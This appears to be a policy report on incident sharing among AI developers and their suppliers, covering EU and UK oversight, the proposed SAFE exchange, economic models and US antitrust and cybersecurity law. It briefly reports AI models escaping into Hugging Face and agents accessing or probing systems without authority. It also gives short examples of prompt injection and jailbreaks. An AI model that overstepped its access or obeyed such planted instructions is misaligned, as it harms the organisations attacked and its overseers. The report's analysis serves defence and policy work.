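The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) relies more on contracts. When a supplier supports a financial firm's critical or important functions, their contract must set out notice periods and what the supplier has to report, according to the text of the law in Advisera's *Article 30*. Each critical supplier has a Lead Overseer, which is one of the three European Supervisory Authorities. The Lead Overseer must assess how the supplier identifies serious incidents and whether the supplier reports them promptly to financial firms, according to the text on EUR-Lex.

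The Lead Overseer can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. If a supplier refuses to provide information, blocks an inspection or fails to report what it has done about a recommendation, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. A company with annual turnover of $365 billion could face fines of about $10 million a day, or $1.8 billion over six months. The overseer cannot impose these fines just because a supplier declines to follow a recommendation.

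A legal requirement does not always give the customer a strong bargaining position. In June 2025 a company complained to EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, that a supplier would not add DORA's terms to their contract unless the company paid for a "regulatory package". The complaint appears in EIOPA's *3370*, which the authority lists as rejected. This is only one company's account, and the description of the supplier as critical was the company's own, made months before the official list of critical suppliers appeared. A small developer without such a law would probably have less success in getting the terms it needs.

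#### Why AI developers do not benefit

Frontier developers buy from the same designated clouds as financial companies, but the UK's notification duties cover only "firms", meaning authorised financial companies, certain payment and other service providers, and operators of financial market infrastructure. Suppose a fault at Microsoft exposes a bank's files and OpenAI's. If the fault qualifies as an incident under the rules, Microsoft must tell the bank what happened and later explain the cause, while what it must tell OpenAI depends on their contract.

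Developers may benefit indirectly if oversight makes cloud services more reliable. But the UK government says oversight covers only the systemic services that suppliers provide to the financial sector, so it is unlikely to cover a cluster of accelerators for training AI models.

In the EU, the Lead Overseer considers customers outside finance mainly because its oversight might accidentally harm them. It must try to avoid disrupting their services. Before it issues a recommendation, the supplier has 30 days to submit evidence of how the proposed change would affect these customers. A developer therefore depends on its supplier to represent its interests, even if the two are rivals.

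British MPs on the Treasury Committee have called on the government to designate major AI providers as well as clouds, Linklaters reported. Designated AI companies would have to send warnings to banks, but would not be entitled to receive any from their own suppliers. Under the UK rules, if a designated cloud could not deliver a systemic service without a developer's model, the cloud would also have to take reasonable steps to make the developer cooperate with regulators.

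Finance also has better records of who depends on whom. EU financial firms keep registers of their technology contracts, which the authorities used to decide which suppliers were critical, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). A similar register for frontier developers would immediately show which of them a fault at a shared supplier could affect, but it would not guarantee that they were warned. Even under the UK rules, a supplier reports to its own affected customers, so if Alder and Cedar were banks, Alder's cloud provider would have no duty to warn Cedar.

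### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group led by Nvidia, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a channel that would include both suppliers and developers. The alliance had formed a week earlier, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting of SAFE. Hugging Face had been the victim of OpenAI's escaped models the month before.

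The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) proposes a way for companies to report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence. The working group, SAFE, would look for recurring failures and publish tests, detection rules and guidance for others to use. Its reviews would cover everything from the model and its safeguards to human operators and suppliers. The draft calls for independent governance so that no single vendor or part of the industry controls the findings.

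Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the draft's detailed terms. Government agencies could take part, but only as observers without control. Members would have to report cases in which an AI system accesses another organisation's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authority to do so. A mistaken belief that the target was simulated would not remove the duty. Members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and follow these deadlines:

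| Deadline | What the member would provide |
|---|---|
| 4 business days | An initial confidential report to SAFE |
| 30 days | A preliminary public report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | An update on repairs |

The first deadline would not have been hard to meet in the summer of 2026. Anthropic published its three incidents on the fourth business day after finding them, and AISI told OpenAI about its model's behaviour on the fourth business day after the first alert. If SAFE had been running, it would probably have helped most by letting someone compare the cases, several of which came from the same testing company.

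SAFE is modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and others report safety problems in confidence. Nvidia's Justin Boitano compared the software that runs an agent and records its actions to an aircraft's flight recorder. Members would have to preserve these records, including the agent's instructions, tool use and access rights. The records would help investigators but can also show how a developer builds its products.

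Companies that disclose embarrassing details would lack the protection of a safe harbour, a legal rule that shields companies from certain claims. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. But companies can support a draft without risk, and one that had a serious incident would have to consider lawsuits and lost customers before disclosing it.

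Nvidia is also in an awkward position because it sells chips to nearly every frontier developer, invests in Anthropic and releases its own AI models. The neutrality principle addresses this, but the drafters would have to turn it into rules about who can read a report. None of the five lead drafters is a leading frontier developer, though those developers' incidents would often be the most informative.

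SAFE would also leave out many of the warnings that developers need from suppliers. Its reporting duties cover what AI systems do, so the altered firmware in the invented case would have to be reported only if an AI system had caused the breach. Chuck Sobey, who chairs the industry conference Chiplet Summit, told Tech Wire Asia (2026) that scrutiny of processors and other components should accompany the alliance's focus on software. Nvidia would be well placed to provide that scrutiny, but it would then be reporting on its own products.

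As published in August, SAFE is a request for comments, not a working exchange. The Linux Foundation invited developers, cloud providers and others to propose changes, but its announcement gave no date for accepting the first report.

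## Why rivals share or hold back

A company can endorse an exchange such as SAFE without giving anything up, but deciding what to tell its rivals after an incident is harder. Economists have modelled this decision since the early years of the ISACs. Their predictions range from no sharing to more sharing in more competitive industries, depending on how they assume a disclosure affects the company that makes it.

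### Free-riding on a partner's spending

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each spend money to protect a set of data. Spending makes a breach less likely, though each extra dollar helps less than the last. If a firm shares some of what it learns, its spending also protects its partner.

Suppose two firms would each spend 10 on protection if they worked alone, and a partner's shared work replaces a firm's own work one for one. If both share half their work, each needs to spend only 6.67 to be as safe as before, because it gets another 3.33 worth of protection from its partner. If one firm then stops sharing, its partner has to spend 10 again. Half of that still protects the firm that stopped, which now spends only 5. The partner gains nothing by continuing to share, and if it stops too, both firms are back to spending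 10.

Gordon and colleagues showed that when an outside body can enforce sharing, it always lowers each firm's total costs, although a firm may cut its own security spending so much that it ends up less secure. When firms choose for themselves, the only equilibrium (a set of choices that neither firm would gain by changing alone) is to share nothing. Free-riding is also typical in later models, according to *Duopoly insurers' incentives for data quality* (2023). Gordon and colleagues proposed that the sharing body charge each member for the losses the others suffer, less a fixed rebate, to give each member as much reason to reduce the others' losses as its own. The body would have to know what every breach had cost, and frontier developers would struggle to agree on how to value a stolen model.

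Two of the model's assumptions fit AI developers poorly. One is that a partner's information reduces the value of a firm's own security work, or at least does not raise it. This is plausible for a collection of jailbreaks, which saves a rival's testers time. But OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to do more security work, by searching its own test records. Gordon and colleagues regarded this kind of response as unrealistic.

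The paper also assumes, for simplicity, that a breach at one firm neither helps nor harms the other. It acknowledges that a firm that profits from its rival's breaches has a further reason to stay silent. A frontier developer might well win customers from a rival whose model was stolen. But it might also suffer if the thieves used that model in an attack and governments responded with stricter rules for all developers.

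### Sharing between competitors

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, added competition for customers. In their model, two firms sell similar products. Each decides how much to spend on security and how much security information to share, then sets its price. Sharing is risky because the information may leak and frighten customers away. But it can also increase demand for the rival's product, since customers have more confidence in a firm that learns from others. The rival will then charge more, which lets the firm that shared raise its price too.

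Sharing softens price competition, so firms share more when their products are closer substitutes and they have more to gain from avoiding a price war. Larger firms also share more, and sharing by one firm encourages its rival to do the same.

These results depend on customers rewarding cooperation. If sharing reduces demand for the partner's product, firms in the model share nothing. Free-riding can also return when security costs grow with sales, because a shared solution then lowers the rival's costs and makes it easier for the rival to cut prices.

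Frontier developers' large size and similar products might favor extensive sharing, but they also compete on what their AI models can do, not only on price, and the economic model leaves this out. Customers also cannot easily reward sharing they cannot see, and the Frontier Model Forum does not publish how much each member contributes. Some of the developers' security costs do grow with sales, since a filter that checks every request costs more to run as use increases.

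Gal-Or and Ghose also found that firms share more when one commits first and the other follows. The commitment has to be firm enough for a rival to rely on. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a score of 50% for sharing information with peers and governments because its framework used vague terms such as "may" and "aim to". Few rivals would change their own policies in response to such a vague commitment.

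### Security that depends on others

A company may also have a selfish reason to warn its rivals if their weaknesses can harm it. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) gives the example of airlines that transfer bags to one another. An airline can screen the bags it checks in but has no time to screen those transferred from other airlines.

In their example, screening costs 185 and removes a 20% chance of losing 1,000, so it saves 200 and is worth buying. If a second airline does not screen, there is also a 10% chance that one of its bags destroys the first airline's plane. Screening is now worth only 180, because in a tenth of cases the plane would be lost anyway. The first airline will therefore screen if the second does, and not otherwise. The same is true of the second, so there are two stable outcomes, in which both screen or neither does. In general, this happens when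 the cost of protection, *c*, lies in the range:

pL(1 − q) < c < pL

Here *p* is the chance of a loss from the airline's own bags, *q* is the chance of a loss from the other airline's bags, and *L* is the size of the loss.

This problem is easier to solve than free-riding because neither airline wants to stop screening while the other continues. Each mainly needs assurance that the other will screen. Kunreuther and Heal suggested that an industry association could require screening and let its members refuse bags from airlines that did not comply. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extended the theory to firms that differ from one another and worked out when a change by some will lead the rest to follow.

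Contagion is worse on a computer network, where one infected machine can reach all the others. With the same figures and six firms, a firm whose five rivals are all unprotected faces a 41% chance of infection from them (1 − 0.9⁵), so its own protection is worth only 118. That value falls towards zero as more unprotected firms join.

The theory fits frontier developers' common vendors better than the developers themselves, which do not share a single network in this way. A break-in at one developer rarely gives the intruder direct access to another. But a developer that carefully protects its training material gains less from doing so if its rivals' carelessness lets an intruder into a contractor that holds everyone's material. In the airline example, an airline that already screens would save 100 if it could persuade the other to start, so it would gladly pay something to send a warning.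 The assumption that all firms are alike is less realistic, since a company with its own data centres has less to fear from a rival's cloud account than one that rents.

### A repeated game among six firms

Companies that expect to need each other's warnings again have another reason to share. *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) models sharing as a game that the same firms play many times. In the simplest version, a firm gains a fixed amount from every other firm that discloses and loses a fixed amount if it discloses its own information.

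As an illustration, suppose that six firms each have something to disclose in every round. A firm that discloses loses 3, and each of the other five gains 1. If everyone discloses, each firm gains 5 and loses 3, for a net gain of 2. A firm that withholds while the others disclose keeps the full 5. If nobody discloses, everyone gets 0. In a single round, a firm does better by 3 if it withholds, whatever the others do.

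Now let the game continue, and suppose that if anyone withholds, the others find out at once and all sharing ends. How much a firm cares about this depends on its discount factor, δ (delta), which is the value it places today on a gain of 1 in the next round. A firm that always shares expects 2 + 2δ + 2δ² and so on, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ). A firm that withholds gets 5 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing lasts if:

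2 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5, which means δ ≥ 3/5

If legal or reputational exposure raises the cost of each disclosure by half, from 3 to 4.5, the net gain from sharing falls from 2 to 0.5. The condition becomes 0.5/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 0.9, so sharing is possible only among very patient firms.

A firm's patience, measured by its discount factor, depends on both how much it values the future and how likely it thinks sharing is to continue. A firm that values the future as much as the present, but sees a one in ten chance each round that sharing will end anyway, has a discount factor of 0.9. A developer that expects to pull far enough ahead to no longer need its rivals' warnings would have a lower discount factor.

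### When withholding is hard to see

If a developer finds a flaw and says nothing, its rivals may never learn there was anything to disclose, so it is unrealistic to assume that everyone immediately notices when one withholds information.

Return to the original cost of 3 and a discount factor of 0.9. Sharing for ever is then worth 2/0.1, or 20. Suppose the others detect withholding with probability *m* in the round when it happens, and never discover it later. A firm that withholds once gets 5 immediately. If it escapes detection, it can look forward to another 20 starting in the next round, which is worth 18 today. It will keep sharing only if:

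5 + 18(1 − m) ≤ 20, which means m ≥ 1/6

A firm that plans to withhold in every round faces the same threshold of one in six. That threshold is easy to meet, but it rises quickly as firms lose more by disclosing.

| Cost of each disclosure | Discount factor needed if withholding is always detected | Chance of detection needed at a discount factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 17% |
| 3.5 | 0.7 | 26% |
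| 4 | 0.8 | 44% |
| 4.5 | 0.9 | 100% |

With the extra exposure of 1.5, sharing fails if there is any chance that withholding will go undetected. Legal protection and audits that detect withholding can therefore partly replace each other, because companies need less monitoring when disclosure exposes them to less risk.

False accusations are a problem too. If the members wrongly suspect each honest firm in 2% of rounds, they will suspect at least one of the six in about 11% of rounds. If the first suspicion ended all sharing, the arrangement would last about nine rounds on average, even if everyone cooperated.

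Naghizadeh and Liu showed that better rules are possible if an independent body rates how fully each firm discloses, or if the members tell one another whom they suspect. In their two-firm example, a bad rating shifts future benefits from the suspected firm to the other one instead of ending the arrangement. They proved that firms can keep sharing fully despite imperfect ratings if they are patient enough, but did not work out how patient firms must be for a given level of accuracy.

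### What small numbers change

Six firms can monitor each other more easily than six hundred. Their security teams probably know one another, and a member that never contributes will stand out. Any firm can also withhold its next warning from a rival that has stopped sending warnings.

Sharing in a small group can also collapse if a few members leave. In the six-firm game, if one firm leaves, each remaining member receives only 4 and needs a discount factor of at least 0.75 to keep sharing. If another leaves, the benefit equals the cost and nobody gains from sharing. A larger group would have a wider margin of benefit over cost, though not as wide as adding up every member's reports would suggest, because members with the same suppliers often report the same things.

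A disclosure is also worth more to each rival when there are few rivals. A retailer that helps one of a thousand competitors barely affects its own sales. But suppose a developer loses 0.3 in business for each of the five rivals it helps. That adds 1.5 to the cost of sharing, so sharing requires a discount factor of 0.9 even without any legal risk.

A warning about a dangerous capability also suggests that the sender's model is advanced. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, modelled a laboratory that can publish proof of a hazard and a rival that may respond by speeding up its research. In the model, laboratories with a valuable lead have the most to lose from this response, so they stay silent more often. In one numerical example, 18% of advanced laboratories with evidence of a hazard publish it, compared with 28% of less advanced ones, and the rival speeds up after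 61% of warnings. Larger rewards for publishing lead to more warnings but more racing too, and beyond a certain point they increase the risk of an accident.

Ding then added a confidential channel for reporting the hazard to the people who can fix it. With this channel, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the share of advanced laboratories that report the hazard, publicly or privately, rises to 31%. The benefit depends on the rival not seeing the confidential report. Under the Forum's agreement, information goes directly to rivals, so the agreement would not have this effect. A report to a chip maker might have it, provided the chip maker did not pass the report on.

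There is some evidence that developers react to news of progress elsewhere. OpenAI has said that it began a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Ding cites this as an example of a developer responding to competition, but the rumours concerned mathematics, not a safety warning.

### What a supplier has to lose

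A supplier that warns of a flaw in its own product may lose customers, but it may lose many more if it says nothing and they find out. Suppose a cloud provider would lose five times as much business if the flaw were exposed after it stayed silent as it would by giving a warning. It then loses less on average by staying silent if the chance of exposure is below one in five. Customers that share what they find make exposure more likely, so a channel among developers could make suppliers more honest even if the suppliers did not belong to it.

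Long contracts weaken both effects. Anthropic has committed to minimum payments, so its three main clouds would lose little business in the short term whether they gave a warning or were caught withholding one. A chip maker that cannot meet demand has even less to fear, because customers that leave have few places to go. Oracle is in a weaker position, since so much of its AI business comes from OpenAI.

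Suppliers will probably warn customers more readily about faults their competitors share than about faults only they have. If a cloud provider reports a flaw in Nvidia's chips, its customers have little reason to leave, because most other clouds offer the same chips, but a flaw in the provider's own network gives them a good reason to move. Developers should therefore worry most about late warnings of faults that only one supplier has.

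Investing in a developer gives a supplier a modest reason to help it. A supplier that owned 14% of a developer would bear 14% of any fall in the developer's value after a theft. If the supplier also trained competing models, it might gain more from the developer's troubles than it lost on its stake.

### What makes firms contribute

Researchers have modelled information sharing much more often than they have collected data on it. The review *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024) counted 12 modelling studies of threat information sharing. One survey of incentives and barriers had only 25 respondents.

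A company that keeps a security incident to itself may be free-riding, hoping to benefit from what others share, or it might only be protecting its reputation. Gordon and colleagues cited a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after an incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC. This is consistent with free-riding, but many of the companies may not have belonged to an ISAC. Naghizadeh and Liu cited two studies that found companies lost market value after announcing breaches. Those announcements were public, so a confidential warning should do less damage unless it leaks.

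*To share or not to share* (Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues, 2019) studied individuals, whereas the economic models treat each company as a single decision-maker. The researchers surveyed 262 members of one ISAC and measured how often and how intensively each person shared. They expected people to share more if they thought it worthwhile, hoped for something useful in return, wanted a good reputation or trusted the information they received, and less if sharing took a lot of effort. They found significant associations between behaviour and sharing, but a survey like this cannot easily show causation. A companion paper, *Incentives for Human Agents to Share Security Information*, also examined barriers within the members' institutions. Such barriers may matter more at frontier developers, where an engineer who trusts a colleague at a rival company may still need a lawyer's approval to send a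 warning.

Other evidence contradicts the prediction that nobody will share. Both the exchange between security vendors and the US government's indicator programme rely on a few large contributors. Some firms evidently gain enough from sharing to contribute even while others free-ride. The repeated game with six identical firms does not predict this pattern, because in that game sharing ends when one firm stays silent.

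The test incidents of 2026 give mixed support to the idea that firms disclose when they expect to be found out. Outsiders already knew about every incident OpenAI disclosed. Anthropic could more easily have stayed silent, because the victims in its cases had noticed nothing. It may have expected the fault at Irregular to come out through another client, but it disclosed its cases within days.

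## Legal protection for sharing: antitrust, liability and disclosure

In the six-firm game, raising the cost of each disclosure by half ended sharing among all but very patient firms. Legal risk could easily add that much to the cost. Before a developer warns a rival, its lawyers will want to know whether the conversation could break competition law, whether anyone could sue over it, and whether the warning might become public. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 settles most of these questions for ordinary computer attacks. It fits warnings about AI models less well, and Congress has extended it only for short periods since September 2025.

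### What rivals may tell one another

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Price-fixing is illegal whatever its effects, and executives can go to prison for it. Courts judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason, which weighs harms against benefits. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court held that such exchanges are not automatically illegal, and that the structure of the industry and the nature of the information both matter. A company that loses a private antitrust suit normally pays three times the damage it caused.

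Exchanging information is legally riskier when a few companies dominate a market. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), the Supreme Court found that 18 box makers had broken the law by telling one another their latest prices on request. Together they accounted for about 90% of shipments from plants in the southeastern United States. The risk also depends on the kind of information. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a case about 14 oil companies that had exchanged salary data, a federal appeals court was more suspicious of information that was current, specific and hidden from the public.

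There are fewer frontier developers than there were box makers, and useful facts about a safety problem are often recent, specific and secret. The information most likely to create antitrust problems would be prices, computing costs, spare capacity, customers' names, launch dates and the abilities of unreleased models.

A safety motive does not excuse an agreement to compete less. A society of professional engineers banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. Alder and Birch would run some legal risk if they exchanged test results and each decided alone to delay a launch, but they would run a much larger risk if they agreed to delay together.

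### The 2014 statement and later guidance

In April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce antitrust law, said in a joint policy statement that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Their main reason was that threat information is usually technical, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file, and does not reveal a company's prices, output or business plans to rivals.

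The statement drew on a letter that the Justice Department sent in 2000 to the Electric Power Research Institute, which wanted energy companies to exchange security information. The department had no plans to challenge the scheme, partly because the institute would exclude discussions of prices, purchasing and future product innovation. AI developers could easily agree not to discuss prices, but excluding future products would be much harder, because any report on what an unreleased model can do describes a future product.

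Since then the agencies have withdrawn more general guidance than they have added. In 2023 they withdrew their health care statements, which companies in other industries also relied on. The statements described a "safety zone" for exchanges of price and cost data that a third party managed. The data had to be more than three months old and come from at least five providers, none of which could account for more than a quarter of any statistic. Six developers might have met the numerical tests, but a warning about an attack would be almost useless after three months. In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, without replacing them at the time. They left the 2014 cybersecurity statement in place.

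None of this guidance deals with model behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum's director was still asking for government guidance on distillation in June 2026. The Forum could request a letter of its own from the Justice Department, but such a letter describes only the department's intentions and would not stop a private company from suing.

Two Senate bills dealt with disclosure to the government or the public, but neither would have given rivals an antitrust exemption for exchanging safety information privately. The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would have created a voluntary database of AI incidents, including near misses. The RISE Act of 2025 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they published information about their models.

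In the meantime, an existing law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, might help. It guarantees certain joint ventures a rule-of-reason analysis and, if they notify the government, limits any damages they owe to the actual harm instead of triple that amount. A defence industry consortium filed such a notification in October 2025, according to a Justice Department notice. The law covers the exchange and analysis of research information, so it could suit a joint programme to test safeguards, though participating companies could still lose an antitrust lawsuit.

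### European competition law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans both agreements and looser coordination that restrict competition. A single exchange of information can violate it. If one developer tells another its launch plans, authorities will generally presume that the recipient took them into account, unless it objected or reported the contact. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

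The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors explain how it assesses exchanges of information. As in the United States, sharing technical details of an attack carries much less legal risk than sharing future prices or output. Companies can also defend an otherwise restrictive arrangement if it produces benefits that consumers share, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition.

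EU cybersecurity law encourages sharing but does not exempt it from competition law. DORA, the EU's financial resilience law, lets financial firms exchange threat information in trusted communities, under rules that respect business confidentiality and competition policy. A developer operating in both the EU and the United States would therefore have to check separately that sharing a warning complied with EU law, even when the American Act protected it.

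### What the 2015 Act protects

The Act protects two kinds of information. A "cyber threat indicator" is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as signs that an attacker is scanning a network, a way of defeating a security control, a security vulnerability, or the harm an incident caused. A "defensive measure" is something, such as a detection rule, that detects, prevents or reduces a threat or vulnerability. The term excludes counterattacks that damage someone else's system.

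This is wider than the technical signs of attack that count as indicators in the government's automated sharing programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). The statute would also cover Alder's original warning about the faulty chip, even if nobody had yet exploited the flaw.

Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. It can do this by hand or with software. Birch should delete the names of ordinary users from any logs it shares, but it can usually keep an attacker's email address. The Congressional Research Service reports that recent inspector general reviews found no cases of companies or agencies sharing personal information in violation of the Act.

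A company that follows the rules gets several protections:

- **Liability.** Nobody can sue it for sharing or receiving the information. Customers can still sue over the break-in itself.
- **Antitrust.** Private companies may exchange indicators, defensive measures and help with a threat, provided they do so for a cybersecurity purpose.
- **Public records.** Indicators and defensive measures that it gives to the government are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and from similar state laws.
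- **Legal privilege.** Giving the information to the federal government does not waive privileges such as the confidentiality of communications with a lawyer.

A company that shares information with the federal government generally has to use the channels the Act specifies to keep its liability protection. According to the law firm Hunton, the Act also limits how regulators may use the information they receive.

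The Act's antitrust exemption does not permit boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or "future competitive planning". After a break-in at a shared vendor, Alder could tell Birch how the intruder got in, but the two could not agree to stop buying from the vendor.

The Act also leaves existing contracts in force. It would not have released Alder's cloud provider from its promise to keep the firmware fingerprint confidential, so developers would need contracts that let suppliers pass on threat indicators.

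### Five items, from protected to risky

The table applies American law to information that one developer might send directly to another. It assumes that the 2015 Act is in force.

| Item | Does the 2015 Act cover it? | Antitrust risk without the Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious network address | Yes, once the sender has removed unrelated personal data | Low | Protected |
| A jailbreak | Yes, if it threatens a computer system or its data; otherwise unclear | Low | Doubtful |
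| A dangerous-capability result | Mostly no, except for a specific attack method or software flaw | Moderate, and higher for an unreleased model | Doubtful |
| A cloud capacity shortage | No, unless it describes the harm from an attack | High | Risky |
| A chip delivery date | No | High | Risky |

Congress had information like the network address in mind. A jailbreak is harder to classify because the Act defines security in terms of the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information systems. If a hidden instruction in an email makes an AI assistant send a user's private files to a stranger, it defeats a security control in the ordinary sense, so the Act should cover a description of the attack.

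It is unclear whether the Act covers jailbreaks. Suppose a user persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent. The user has defeated a safeguard but has not stolen data or damaged a computer. A lawyer could argue that making a model behave in ways its developer prohibited harms the integrity of the system. Another could reply that the chatbot produced text as usual and that the user only broke the terms of service. The Act's definition of a threat excludes actions that solely violate consumer terms of service, which could also matter for distillation. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not specifically address AI, and that some observers want Congress to expand its definitions. Even without the Act, sharing jailbreaks seems unlikely to help rivals raise prices.

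Sharing a capability result needs more care because the Act may not cover it. If Alder's model finds a flaw in a common web server, Alder can share the flaw as an indicator under the Act. If the model gives useful help with a biological weapon, the Act probably does not apply, because no computer is under threat. Antitrust law may still allow Alder to share that result, especially if Alder describes the danger without revealing the model's overall performance or launch date. The Act therefore protects much of what the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to share about vulnerabilities and threats, but little about capabilities of concern, the category most specific to frontier AI.

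The last two items reveal to rivals how much computing capacity a developer will have to sell. If Cedar learns that Alder will be short of capacity until March, it can safely keep its own prices high. When a security flaw causes the shortage, Alder should report the flaw but not how many machines it has lost. A developer may discuss delivery dates with its chip maker as part of an ordinary purchase. Rivals take a legal risk if they use the chip maker to pass such dates to each other, because courts can treat coordination through a shared supplier as an agreement between the rivals. Sharing a date that a company has already published carries much less risk.

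### The lapse and the short extensions

Congress originally authorized the Act for about ten years, so its protections expired on 30 September 2025. The dates below come from the legal blog Inside Privacy, Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) and *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026).

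| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The Act expires |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress revives it until 30 January 2026 |
| 3 February 2026 | President Trump signs an extension to 30 September, backdated to the original expiry |
| September 2026 | A stopgap funding package moves the expiry to 11 December |
| 8 December 2026 | House members introduce a spending bill with another short extension |

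As of 8 December, the Act was due to expire that Friday unless Congress acted. The House bill would fund the government until 19 March 2027, while senators were negotiating a larger package. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal. Senator Rand Paul, the outgoing chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, has been the main obstacle. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Paul would accept a long renewal only if it included a provision on speech.

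Information that companies shared while the Act was in force stays protected even if the Act expires again. The February extension also covered the earlier gap, but no company could have known in October 2025 that it would. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warned that the short renewals and occasional lapses made it difficult for companies to plan. A frontier developer negotiating an agreement with five rivals and several suppliers would have to decide what happens to each kind of report if the Act lapses. It could write stricter rules for any lapse, or design the whole agreement as if the Act did not exist.

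A lapse would not make it illegal to share a malicious address, and the 2014 antitrust statement would still offer reassurance. But a company that shared one would lose its explicit protection from lawsuits and its special exemption from public-records laws. Small companies that cannot afford a long legal dispute have the most reason to worry about losing these protections.

### From CIPAC to ANCHOR-CI

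Companies also share information when they meet officials as a group. The US Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) normally requires groups that give the government collective advice to announce their meetings and open them to the public. For almost 20 years, companies and officials could avoid this requirement by meeting through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which was exempt. CISA (2024) explained that, without the exemption, sensitive information presented at CIPAC meetings would have become public automatically.

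The Department of Homeland Security ended CIPAC in March 2025. On 1 July 2026 it established a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), through a notice in the Federal Register. The notice exempts ANCHOR-CI from the Federal Advisory Committee Act because its councils will discuss sensitive matters, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. Meetings are closed to the public, but CISA must post their agendas, according to AFCEA, an association for defence and technology professionals. ANCHOR-CI will last two years unless the department extends it.

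The Department of Homeland Security's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2022) contains the same exemption, although CyberScoop presented it as a key difference between CIPAC and ANCHOR-CI. The more important changes are in who can take part. CIPAC worked mainly through councils for 16 established sectors, whereas ANCHOR-CI also allows councils for regions, industries and problems that cross sectors. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* notes that cloud providers and data centre operators had no obvious place in the old system. In CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former CISA official suggested that AI threats could have their own cross-sector council. CISA's director would approve its members and could remove them, so it would be less independent than the old councils, which industry largely ran.

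Industry groups are more worried about legal protection. WaterISAC complained in *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) that the new framework lacks CIPAC's liability protections. An anonymous former official in CyberScoop's *Sources* likewise described CIPAC as a liability shield for conversations among many companies and agencies. The official said the 2015 Act covers only "one to one" conversations between a company and the government.

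The official documents do not support either description very well. CIPAC's 2022 charter grants no immunity from lawsuits or antitrust claims. Its last renewal, in November 2024, made only "administrative updates" and clarifications, according to CISA's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2024). Under the charter, meetings were closed and participants were to mark any information that another law protected. CIPAC's records were still subject to FOIA, although officials could withhold trade secrets and some other material. The 2015 Act explicitly lets private companies share with one another, so a group of them can use it. The former official had a better point about wide-ranging conversations, because the Act protects indicators and defensive measures but not everything else that executives might say in a meeting.

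The change therefore matters less to AI developers than one might expect from the dispute. FACA does not apply when companies meet without the government, and CISA confirmed that meetings held only to brief officials did not need CIPAC's protection either. Alder could have told CISA about its faulty chip during the 15 months when neither CIPAC nor ANCHOR-CI existed. Developers and suppliers would need an ANCHOR-CI council to agree in private on joint advice to the government, but the council would not protect what they told one another about delivery dates.

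### Whether legal doubt stops companies from sharing

Many companies say they need legal protection. A coalition of 35 industry groups urged Congress in November 2026 to renew the 2015 Act (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). The Congressional Research Service thought companies might share less if the Act expired, and even that the exchange of threat information and the market for security services "may collapse". Meanwhile, the federal AI task force discussed at a November meeting how to encourage critical industries to report AI-powered attacks, according to a Reuters account relayed by EconoTimes (*AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026).

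Information sharing seems unlikely to collapse completely without the Act, because companies had been exchanging warnings through ISACs for about 15 years before it existed. The Act has not guaranteed participation either, since most participants in the government's automated programme left after 2020, while the law was fully in force.

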